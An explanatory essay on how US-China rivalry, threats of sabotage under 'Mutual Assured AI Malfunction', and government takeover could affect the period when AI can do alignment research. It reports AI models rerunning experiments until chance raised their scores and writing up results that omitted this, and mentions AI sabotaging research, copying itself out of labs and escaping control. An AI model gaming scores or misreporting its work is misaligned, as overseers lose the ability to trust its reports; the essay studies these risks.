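# How US-China rivalry, sabotage threats and government takeover could affect AI-assisted alignment research

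## The period when AI can do alignment research, and how states could change it

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Engineers train a large neural network on text and graded tasks instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the result may flatter its users, cheat on tests or give a false account of its own work. Alignment researchers look for training methods that prevent such faults, build monitors that flag them, and try to work out what goes on inside the network. Much of this work happens at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The work is motivated by a fear that systems far more capable than people could act against human interests in ways nobody could reverse, and that the research will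 not be ready in time.

Some plans for solving alignment in time rely on AI systems to do most of the research. These plans need a period of months or years in which the systems are good enough to help but not yet able to do terrible damage. How long that period lasts, and what the systems work on during it, depends partly on governments, especially those of the United States and China.

### Why hand the research to AI

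The argument is mostly about speed. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described two feedback loops. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable, and the more capable systems then do that work faster. In the other, AI labour makes AI safer, which lets people safely use stronger systems to do more safety work. If AI does the capability work while safety work depends on a small number of human experts, capability will advance faster than safety. Staff are already short. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

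Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds an argument that doesn't depend on time pressure. Suppose the near-term goal is a system that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, would meet that description, so the near-term goal cannot be harder to reach than aligned superintelligence. People who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could therefore also build the near-term system, and would then have its help with the rest. Carlsmith thinks this first step is much easier than the whole task, but acknowledges that others disagree.

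Critics say the plan gets the order wrong. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, hold that people must solve alignment before they can trust AI labour with it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment research group, go further and have doubted that unenhanced humans should attempt the problem at all. Carlsmith responds by dividing the research into two parts. Experiments can check a good deal of it, much as they check ordinary science. The rest is conceptual and is checked mainly by people thinking hard, so mistakes or deliberate sabotage by the AI could go unnoticed. He proposes automating the checkable part first and using it to build better checks for the conceptual part. This is a reasonable answer if the checkable part is large and comes early, but nobody has shown that it will be.

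### The alignment window

The alignment window is the period in which AI systems can do much useful alignment research but cannot yet cause or enable a catastrophe. The term adapts Carlsmith's "sweet spot", in which AI could radically improve how humanity handles the alignment problem but has no option to disempower humanity, given the safeguards around it. The alignment window excludes other safety uses of AI that Carlsmith includes, such as cyber defence and help with international coordination. It also closes if AI lets people cause a catastrophe.

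The start and end of this period can both change. Better safeguards delay the end. For instance, stronger computer security makes it harder for a system to copy itself out of a lab. But there may be no period to extend, because AI could become able to do first-rate alignment research and to overpower people at the same time. Capability could also advance so quickly that the period ends almost as soon as it starts. People might also fail to get good work out of systems that are capable of it.

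One commenter on the essay objected that capability is not a single scale, and that the most capable AI a company could run safely if it did everything right may be very different from what it will run safely in practice. Carlsmith accepts that his essay simplifies in both ways. The second simplification matters a lot for questions about states, because pressure from a government in a hurry would probably widen the gap between what a company could run safely and what it will. Systems that can do alignment research can probably also do capability research, and if their owners use them for that, the window will close sooner.

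### How far AI research labour had come by late 2026

AI research labour means research done by AI systems, limited by the computing power available to run them and their experiments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks one component of it with the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR also had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains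 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a whole research project. It gave two models 3,000 hours each on AI chips, told them to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance gave them a better score. One write-up left this out, and the other barely mentioned it. The test covers only one technique, and newer models did better, though they had probably seen the human paper in training. For alignment research, the misleading write-ups may matter more than the 15% figure, because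 a human had to check every result.

Evidence from inside a lab looks quite different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to the company's data. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that the pace of capability progress has roughly doubled, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase is probably due to AI. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

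A doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to research labour, which Cotra (2026) roughly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, it must grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises today's estimate to perhaps ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls this very uncertain. The calculation still implies that adding labour without adding chips for experiments yields less and less progress.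 Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that scarce computing power will hold research back, but not a milder version in which the shortage starts to matter later.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI had older models do an entire project alone, while at Anthropic people still work alongside newer ones. METR (2026), in a review of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. So intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with no human in the loop, had probably not begun. There is also reason to discount the time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with companies' internal figures, both at an 80% success rate. The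 extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's own work and 41 times too long for Google's.

AI has produced strong but narrow results in alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score was the fraction of the stronger model's potential that the training recovered. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% in a week, and that AI agents then reached 97% in five more days at a cost of about $18,000. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then vanished in production.

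The results of a later study held up better outside their original setting. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on reducing ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could always measure their progress. Much of what worries alignment researchers has no such benchmark. By late 2026, AI therefore seems able to do alignment research where progress can be measured, but it is doubtful whether it can do the rest.

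### The rivalry, and four ways a state can change the window

American companies lead in AI by a matter of months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top places on Epoch AI's capabilities index in October 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese labs, and Mantell and Stewart put the best of them six to seven months behind the top closed models in cybersecurity. This measures the national gap only indirectly, because it covers one field and leaves out whatever the labs on either side have not released. Half a year is a fair working estimate, with a wide margin of error. A handful of companies train and run the leading models in large data centres, so a government that wants to interfere, at home or abroad, has few targets to consider.

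A state can end the alignment window, for example by destroying the data centres that run the research. It can shorten the window by pushing its labs to race, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner. It can lengthen the window by holding capability back while safety research continues. An agreement with a rival might achieve this, as might pacing (deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up). Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, think threats of sabotage might also achieve it. A state can also redirect labour within the window, taking it for military and cyber work or, in principle, ordering more of it into alignment. A government takeover of the labs would make either order easier to give.

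Carlsmith points out that a month of delay is worth more once AI can use it for safety research than it is earlier. But slowing down early may also be practice for slowing down later, and Carlsmith concedes that plans to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment deserve suspicion. A country with a lead of about half a year would lose it by slowing down alone for much longer than that.

A simple model keeps the four changes apart:

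alignment work done = months in the window × AI research labour per month × alignment share

The alignment share is the fraction of AI research labour that goes to alignment rather than to capabilities, products or state missions. In the baseline case, a window of 12 months with 100 units of labour a month and a 10% alignment share gives 12 × 100 × 10% = 120 units of alignment work. These numbers and the variations below are illustrative, not estimates.

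| Case | Months | Labour per month | Alignment share | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 100 | 10% | 120 |
| An attack ends the window early | 3 | 100 | 10% | 30 |
| Racing shortens it | 8 | 100 | 10% | 80 |
| An agreement lengthens it | 18 | 100 | 10% | 180 |
| A crisis redirects labour | 12 | 100 | 4% | 48 |
| Sabotage doubles the time but destroys chips | 24 | 40 | 10% | 96 |

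Because the terms multiply, a longer window may not produce more alignment work. In the last case, the window is twice as long but less alignment work gets done, since alignment researchers lost their chips along with everyone else. For the same reason, raising the share from 10% to 20% does as much as extending the window from one year to two.

The model leaves out the quality of the work, so it counts a misleading write-up of the kind Epoch AI found, or research that an AI has quietly sabotaged, the same as a sound result. It also leaves out rising capability. If effective labour doubled every four months, the three thirds of a 12-month window would yield work in the ratio 1:2:4. Losing the last four months would then remove four-sevenths of the total, compared with one-third in the simple model. The model also ignores whether labs adopt the results, and it gives full credit to a method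 that succeeds on small models but fails in production. Finally, it gives no figure for how many units would be enough. Carlsmith allows that for some versions of the problem, no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough, in which case a longer window helps mainly by giving people time to find that out and stop.

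## The case that threats of sabotage would hold AI development back

Most ways of lengthening the alignment window need companies or governments to agree to slow down. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, doubts that companies will agree, because competition leaves them little choice. In March 2025 he proposed a different route with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence. Any state that tried would expect others to disable its project, so it would hold back. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If its argument is right, the result would be a forced slowdown, a limit on AI progress that a state accepts because rivals threaten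 sabotage or carry it out.

The paper predicts that MAIM is where things are heading anyway and recommends that states work to keep it stable. The prediction and the recommendation could be right or wrong independently, since threats might slow AI and still be a bad idea, or be a good idea that no government takes up. Hendrycks posted a commentary on the paper titled *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence). In response, one reader who broadly admired the work complained that the authors were presenting what they wanted as inevitable in the hope of making it so.

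### From a threat to survival to restraint

The argument starts from the claim that if a state builds a superintelligence, rival governments have reason to fear for their survival whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it could gain a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure rival governments. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.

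A strategic monopoly probably requires a way around nuclear deterrence, which Hendrycks's commentary concedes is a high bar. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he suggested that AI might get around deterrence by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or by designing missile defences good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes the counterargument that even a superintelligence might miss dozens of warheads, which would be enough to retaliate with.

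The argument can hold despite that doubt, because it depends on what governments fear, not on whether the fear is correct. Governments also don't have to take the alignment problem seriously. A government that thinks superintelligence is possible and perfectly controllable still has a reason to stop a rival from getting it first.

It is less clear whether governments do fear this. In March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier that China was probably not yet paying attention to the idea. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that by September 2026 China's state security minister had written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This suggests some increase in concern, but fear for infrastructure falls well short of fear of subjugation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes the larger fear seriously and proposes ways for the United States to reassure other countries,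 such as building respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. It warns that adversaries may otherwise be tempted into preventive conflict, meaning attacks meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

The argument also requires that states be able to disable one another's AI projects, and the authors argue that states currently can. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to hide easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most labs is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

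Defending against sabotage is possible but slow. The obvious way to protect a data centre from missiles is to build it deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during those extra years, and building underground would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff. The delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the money. If an ordinary data centre takes 18 months to build, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. The American lead over China is roughly half a year, so the US would lose the race if it stopped to build one.

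The argument is that each side holds back because it expects sabotage. Sabotage doesn't have to be certain for this to work, as a small calculation shows. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries should race to build human-level AI, starts with payoffs for two states that can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, which the article later cuts to 1 to reflect the dangers of racing. With the original payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

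Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the rival disables a lone racer's project with probability *p*, and that the racer then ends up with 1 because it has wasted its money and damaged its relations. Its expected payoff is

4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*,

which drops below 3 once *p* exceeds one-third. A state that holds back also has less to fear, since it can stop a rival that doesn't. But the result is sensitive to the cost of failure. If sabotage only returned the racer to where it would have been by holding back, with a payoff of 3, then racing would be worth trying unless sabotage were certain. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have raised this objection. The deterrent therefore depends on making a failed attempt cost more than no attempt, through wasted investment, lost time or the risk of a wider conflict.

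### The escalation ladder

The authors call an attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They arrange the possible steps on an escalation ladder, an ordered list from mild to severe by which states signal how far they may go:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades the project quietly.
3. Overt cyberattacks on the project or on facilities it depends on.
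4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks, and Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be pretty needless if states had good enough cyber capabilities. Delaney lists methods as severe as nuclear detonations, but thinks China would be much less likely to use the more severe ones.

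The ladder is meant to let a government warn a rival as well as disrupt its project. The government can start with a mild step, see whether the rival changes course, and escalate if it doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, where talks have failed, a government can use a mild attack to show a rival that it has crossed a line. Covert sabotage is less suited to sending this warning. If it looks like a software bug, it delays the project, but the target may simply fix the bug and carry on, so an attacker who wants to change the rival's plans has to let it suspect sabotage.

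### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, so that the attempt gains nothing. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in contrast to deterrence by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

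*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to human-level AI, helps explain why the threat has to come early. For the nuclear case, let *V* be the value of winning, π the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of mounting the strike. Striking pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

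If *D* = 100 and *I* = 1, winning must be worth about 12 to justify a first strike with a 90% chance of success, and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. Weapons that survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, keep π low and the threshold too high to meet, so both sides wait.

In the model's AI race, waiting offers no such safety. The winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate, and if the winner loses control of its AI, both are ruined. Threatening to punish the winner afterwards is therefore useless. In the model, this is a reason to race, but it is equally a reason to threaten a rival's project before it is finished. The assumption of total dominance is strong, though. If some of the loser's warheads would survive an attack, the loser could still retaliate.

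Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't rely on attribution because it doesn't rely on retaliation. Nuclear retaliation requires knowing who attacked. To be deterred from starting a dangerous project, a developer only has to believe that somebody will probably stop it, and a disabled project stays disabled even if nobody identifies the saboteur. They think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the conditions for MAD.

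Deterrence can also protect AI development from sabotage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares MAIM with a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure. Both borrow from nuclear strategy, but Baum's threat discourages the attacks that MAIM depends on. A credible US promise to answer maiming attacks with force would therefore weaken MAIM. Delaney recommends such a promise to people who would rather see America race.

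### Why intelligence recursion is the proposed red line

A red line is an act that is stated or understood to trigger a response. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing one at intelligence recursion, which is AI research with no human in the loop. They choose it because both dangers in their opening dilemma, an unbeatable lead for one state and loss of control, are most likely to arise there. A lead of a few months normally gives little lasting power, since rivals can copy or catch up, but a state that automated the research might make its lead unbeatable before anyone could respond. Loss of control would also be more likely, because human oversight would be weakest when the systems were changing fastest.

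Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of a company with about 200 researchers that builds an AI capable of world-class research and runs 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed. That is 50,000 times the original research labour. Under the rule behind Cotra's rough estimate, methods improve only with the square root of labour unless chips for experiments increase too, so without more chips the company would make about 220 times the progress. Nobody has evidence that the rule holds so far beyond present experience, but a small fraction of that gain would transform a half-year lead.

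Putting the line at recursion would still allow most AI development, including research that AI assists under human direction. Spies or inspectors might also be able to recognise recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat against "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with many definitions) would be too vague to influence anyone. They cite projections that recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

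The boundary is still blurry. People took part in the accelerated research that METR assessed at Anthropic, and a lab could remove them gradually. Delaney points out that a government could exploit this by moving in steps too small to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. This example only partly supports them, because everyone recognises an attack on a power grid as hostile, while automated AI research can look like ordinary product development until quite late.

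The choice of line also affects whether an attack would be preventive or preemptive. The original paper refers to preventive sabotage, while Hendrycks and Khoja refer to preemption, which is a response to a threat believed to be imminent. Preemption describes an attack on a recursion already under way fairly well, but it doesn't describe an attack on a data centre that might one day host one, and that attack would be harder to justify to allies or to the target.

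### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM arises without anyone designing it but needs care to remain stable. Their main precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles could strike first with less fear of retaliation, so each side stayed vulnerable to reassure the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that states will not bury or fortify their data centres. A project that nobody could disable would remove the deterrent, and even a rumour of one might provoke an early attack.

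They apply the same reasoning to computer security. The field often uses a five-level scale, on which the top level can withstand the best-resourced states. Hendrycks's commentary prioritises the third or fourth level, which is good enough against terrorists and disloyal insiders, and treats superpower-proof security as much less crucial. He told Frazier that reaching the top level would take many years, make American labs less competitive and leave the situation less stable. The advice is strange coming from the head of a safety organisation, but it follows from the argument that a government that can see into a rival's project doesn't have to assume the worst about it.

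Several other proposals aim to keep attacks limited. States should make their escalation ladders clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities, much as nuclear planners came to target military bases instead of populations. Hendrycks also wants to avoid cases where disabling a data centre's power supply would cut off a city's electricity. States should also cooperate to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because threats deter only people who care about the consequences.

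Inspections would in time replace some spying. Hendrycks points to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. A state would similarly use its ability to disable a rival's AI project as leverage to demand access. An AI inspector could then examine code inside the data centre and report only whether the project was compliant, so that the owner kept its trade secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest off-switches under joint control, which would let rivals halt a dangerous project without attacking it. They think that states would have little reason to adopt such tools quickly without the pressure of deterrence, and that a voluntary halt would fail without some means of detecting and stopping violations.

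The Cold War precedents give this plan moderate support. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, longer than MAIM's proponents think MAIM needs to last. But the United States withdrew from it in 2002 and from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021. Mutual vulnerability lasted as long as both sides preferred it to the alternatives. That preference could change faster in AI, where a few months of secret progress might decide the contest.

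### A standoff meant to be temporary

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can prevent a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can reliably check one another's conduct. Countries would meanwhile compete in other fields, such as robotics, drones and chip manufacturing. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend MAIM to last for decades, and would like it to end in a supervised recursion, in which several states let AI improve itself slowly, accept little risk and agree beforehand on how to share the benefits.

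There are also technical reasons to expect that deterrence would hold AI back only for a time. *Against racing to AGI* observes that better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one large data centre, so sabotage can do little to stop them. As they improve, and as developers learn to spread training over many sites, a project will eventually be able to pass the old frontier without presenting a large target. The article concludes that deterrence would slow AI but not halt it permanently. It considers the idea worth further scrutiny because the delay could allow time for technical and social safeguards, but it takes no position on whether the overall risk would fall. The gains that build up during a standoff could also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, which is a good reason to have the inspections in place before then.

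### Hendrycks and Khoja's restatement

By September 2025, several critics had said that MAIM had no clear red lines. Others said that it did not meet the conditions under which MAD works, questioned whether any state could gain a decisive lead, or thought that sabotage would not set a determined rival back enough to deter it. Some also warned that attacks based on poor intelligence could escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to this last criticism that superintelligence creates the incentive to sabotage, which would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on foreign AI projects, or military cyber units to prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job even in quiet times. They say that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could start a war in any race, and that MAIM adds order through known steps, discussions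 about red lines and a path to inspection.

Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, but Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the bid for total dominance, which other states could consider an act of war. They admit that few people see it that way yet, but expect opinion to shift as the danger becomes plain. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

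Hendrycks and Khoja's restatement makes a weaker claim for MAIM than the original paper did. They argue that MAIM would help even if a state were determined to build superintelligence despite the threats. The state might avoid the riskiest methods, and it would have to divert resources from research to protection. If it refused every demand for inspection, other states would at least learn its intentions. This is easier to defend than the claim that states will hold back, but it offers less to alignment research. An incentive to sabotage makes attacks likely, but the target may not slow down in response. Unless it does, or the attacks themselves slow it, there will be no more time for alignment research than before.

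Delaney gives rough odds for each step, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if America alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so on his own definitions the chance of such a delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The remaining 17% is the chance that the attacks delay American AI by at least six months but the United States keeps racing with whatever data centres it has left.

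## The case that threats of sabotage would bring war or secrecy

MAIM's supporters expect a threatened state to hold back. But under an older theory in political science, when the relative power of two rivals is about to change, the weaker state may attack while it still can. Critics of MAIM fear this outcome, and some also fear that work on a threatened project would continue in secret, where neither rivals nor safety researchers could see it.

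### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

War is wasteful, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives several reasons they might fight anyway, including the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to the promise, and once it is stronger it will have reason to demand more. The declining state knows this and may fight now to avoid having to accept a worse settlement later. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other and the declining state doesn't expect to be attacked.

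In Fearon's model, the rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. The declining state's cost of war is *c*, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight of each period relative to the one before. The declining state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Suppose the matters in dispute are worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so they are worth 10 in total. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 40% to 44%, the left side is slightly negative, and the declining state keeps the peace even if war would do it no damage.

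Now suppose superintelligence would raise that chance to 100%, so the leader could take everything. The formula doesn't cover this case, but we can compare the outcomes directly. If the laggard waits, the leader can offer it at most all of this year's 1, and it gets nothing afterward. If the laggard fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning all 10, which is worth 6 minus the cost of war. It fights unless war would cost it more than 5, or half the value of everything in dispute. The leader can't prevent this with concessions, because it has too little to hand over before the balance of power shifts.

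An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, explains why the problem would be unusually severe for AI. A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and military cooperation. A state with a strategic monopoly could ignore such penalties, so rivals would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. The essay gives a better than even chance that a state that alone develops superintelligence would gain such a monopoly. If the leader could bind itself to share the benefits, rivals would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. One suggestion is to build AI systems that refuse to help their own government overpower other countries.

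The same theory offers some support for MAIM. Fearon points out that a rising state may choose to limit its new strength to avoid being attacked. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) observes that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they can't, a government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only when it is too late to prevent. Rivals who anticipate this may strike without conclusive evidence.

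So the same threat could produce restraint or war, depending largely on what each side can see. AI is hard to monitor. Satellites can help estimate the size of a data centre, but they reveal little about the algorithms running inside it.

### Whether a rival would expect to be dominated

The steps to which Delaney gave odds come from a reconstruction of the argument for MAIM as three claims:

1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
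2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects to prevent it.
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

The argument is meant to support a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should try to bring about slow development by both countries, under continued threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely path. Critics object to different parts of this argument.

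Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the first claim. They note that AI has advanced steadily and that a sudden jump may never open a large gap. China could also steal the leading model. Even if a decisive lead were coming, leaders would have to be very confident of it before risking a war over it.

Hendrycks and Khoja again rely on their point about intelligence recursion. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that AI's ability to help build better AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. They say governments cannot base their security on the labs being wrong about this. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. Their point about recursion is good, though it depends on how fast a recursion would run. The assumption about Chinese analysts is weaker. Delaney thinks influential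 people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, so the country could be taken by surprise.

Fearon himself has since challenged the first claim on different grounds. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that human-level or even superhuman AI would not undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. For example, a plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to work, would have only a 37% chance of complete success. The defender could also add decoys or smuggle warheads into the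 attacker's country in advance. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

In Fearon's older model, nuclear weapons keep *p*₂ from rising much, at least where a state's survival is at stake, and they make *c* enormous. He concludes that the prospect of a rival developing advanced AI first does not justify preemptive attacks or an intensive arms race. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any single weapon than on the leader's ability to develop and field new ones faster than anyone else. That is a fair point about conventional war, but it doesn't explain how the leader would avoid being hit by a rival's last few dozen nuclear warheads.

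Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that these beliefs will drive decisions to attack, and advises whichever country leads the race not to oversell AI's military potential. He admits that the US government has little influence over this compared with companies that need to excite investors. His RAND colleague Michael Mazarr is less worried. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment offers total dominance. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not yet see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

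### Whether the threats are credible, and whether they are dangerous

Other objections concern the second claim. Mueller, Mazarr and their colleague Iskander Rehman argued early in the debate that the basic threat isn't believable. In Mazarr's summary, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Delaney adds that if China fired its long-range missiles, the United States apparently could not know that they weren't nuclear. A conventional attack on a data centre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war until the missiles landed.

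Cyberattacks carry less risk, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of warning as evidence that vague red lines can deter. If they are right, the warning should also deter China from the more damaging kinds of maiming attack, which would weaken MAIM.

China may also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans do the expensive pioneering, then copy the results and try to use them better. In that case espionage would be more useful to China than sabotage, which would damage the research it hoped to copy.

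Wildeford and Delaney also list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, attacks that are easy to see and trace, and a retaliatory strike that almost certainly succeeds. By their count, MAIM clearly fails four and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation answers the conditions about retaliating and tracing attacks, but a saboteur still has to see the project and be able to stop it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defended MAIM agreed that poor visibility and uncertain results make it less stable than nuclear deterrence.

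The RAND critics' most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. If nobody can tell when a rival's project becomes dangerous, each side will watch the other with what they call "an intensity verging on paranoia", and may attack on a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself. They write that without cooperation, escalation between rational states is unavoidable, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

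Fearon's account of how states send warnings makes it doubtful that MAIM could bring order to the race. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate threats against Serbia. German leaders paid little attention, because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to give a warning that a bluffer would not want to give, which often means running a real risk of war. Discussions about red lines would have the same problem. The mild early attacks on the escalation ladder would be more convincing because they would risk war, but that risk would also make them dangerous.

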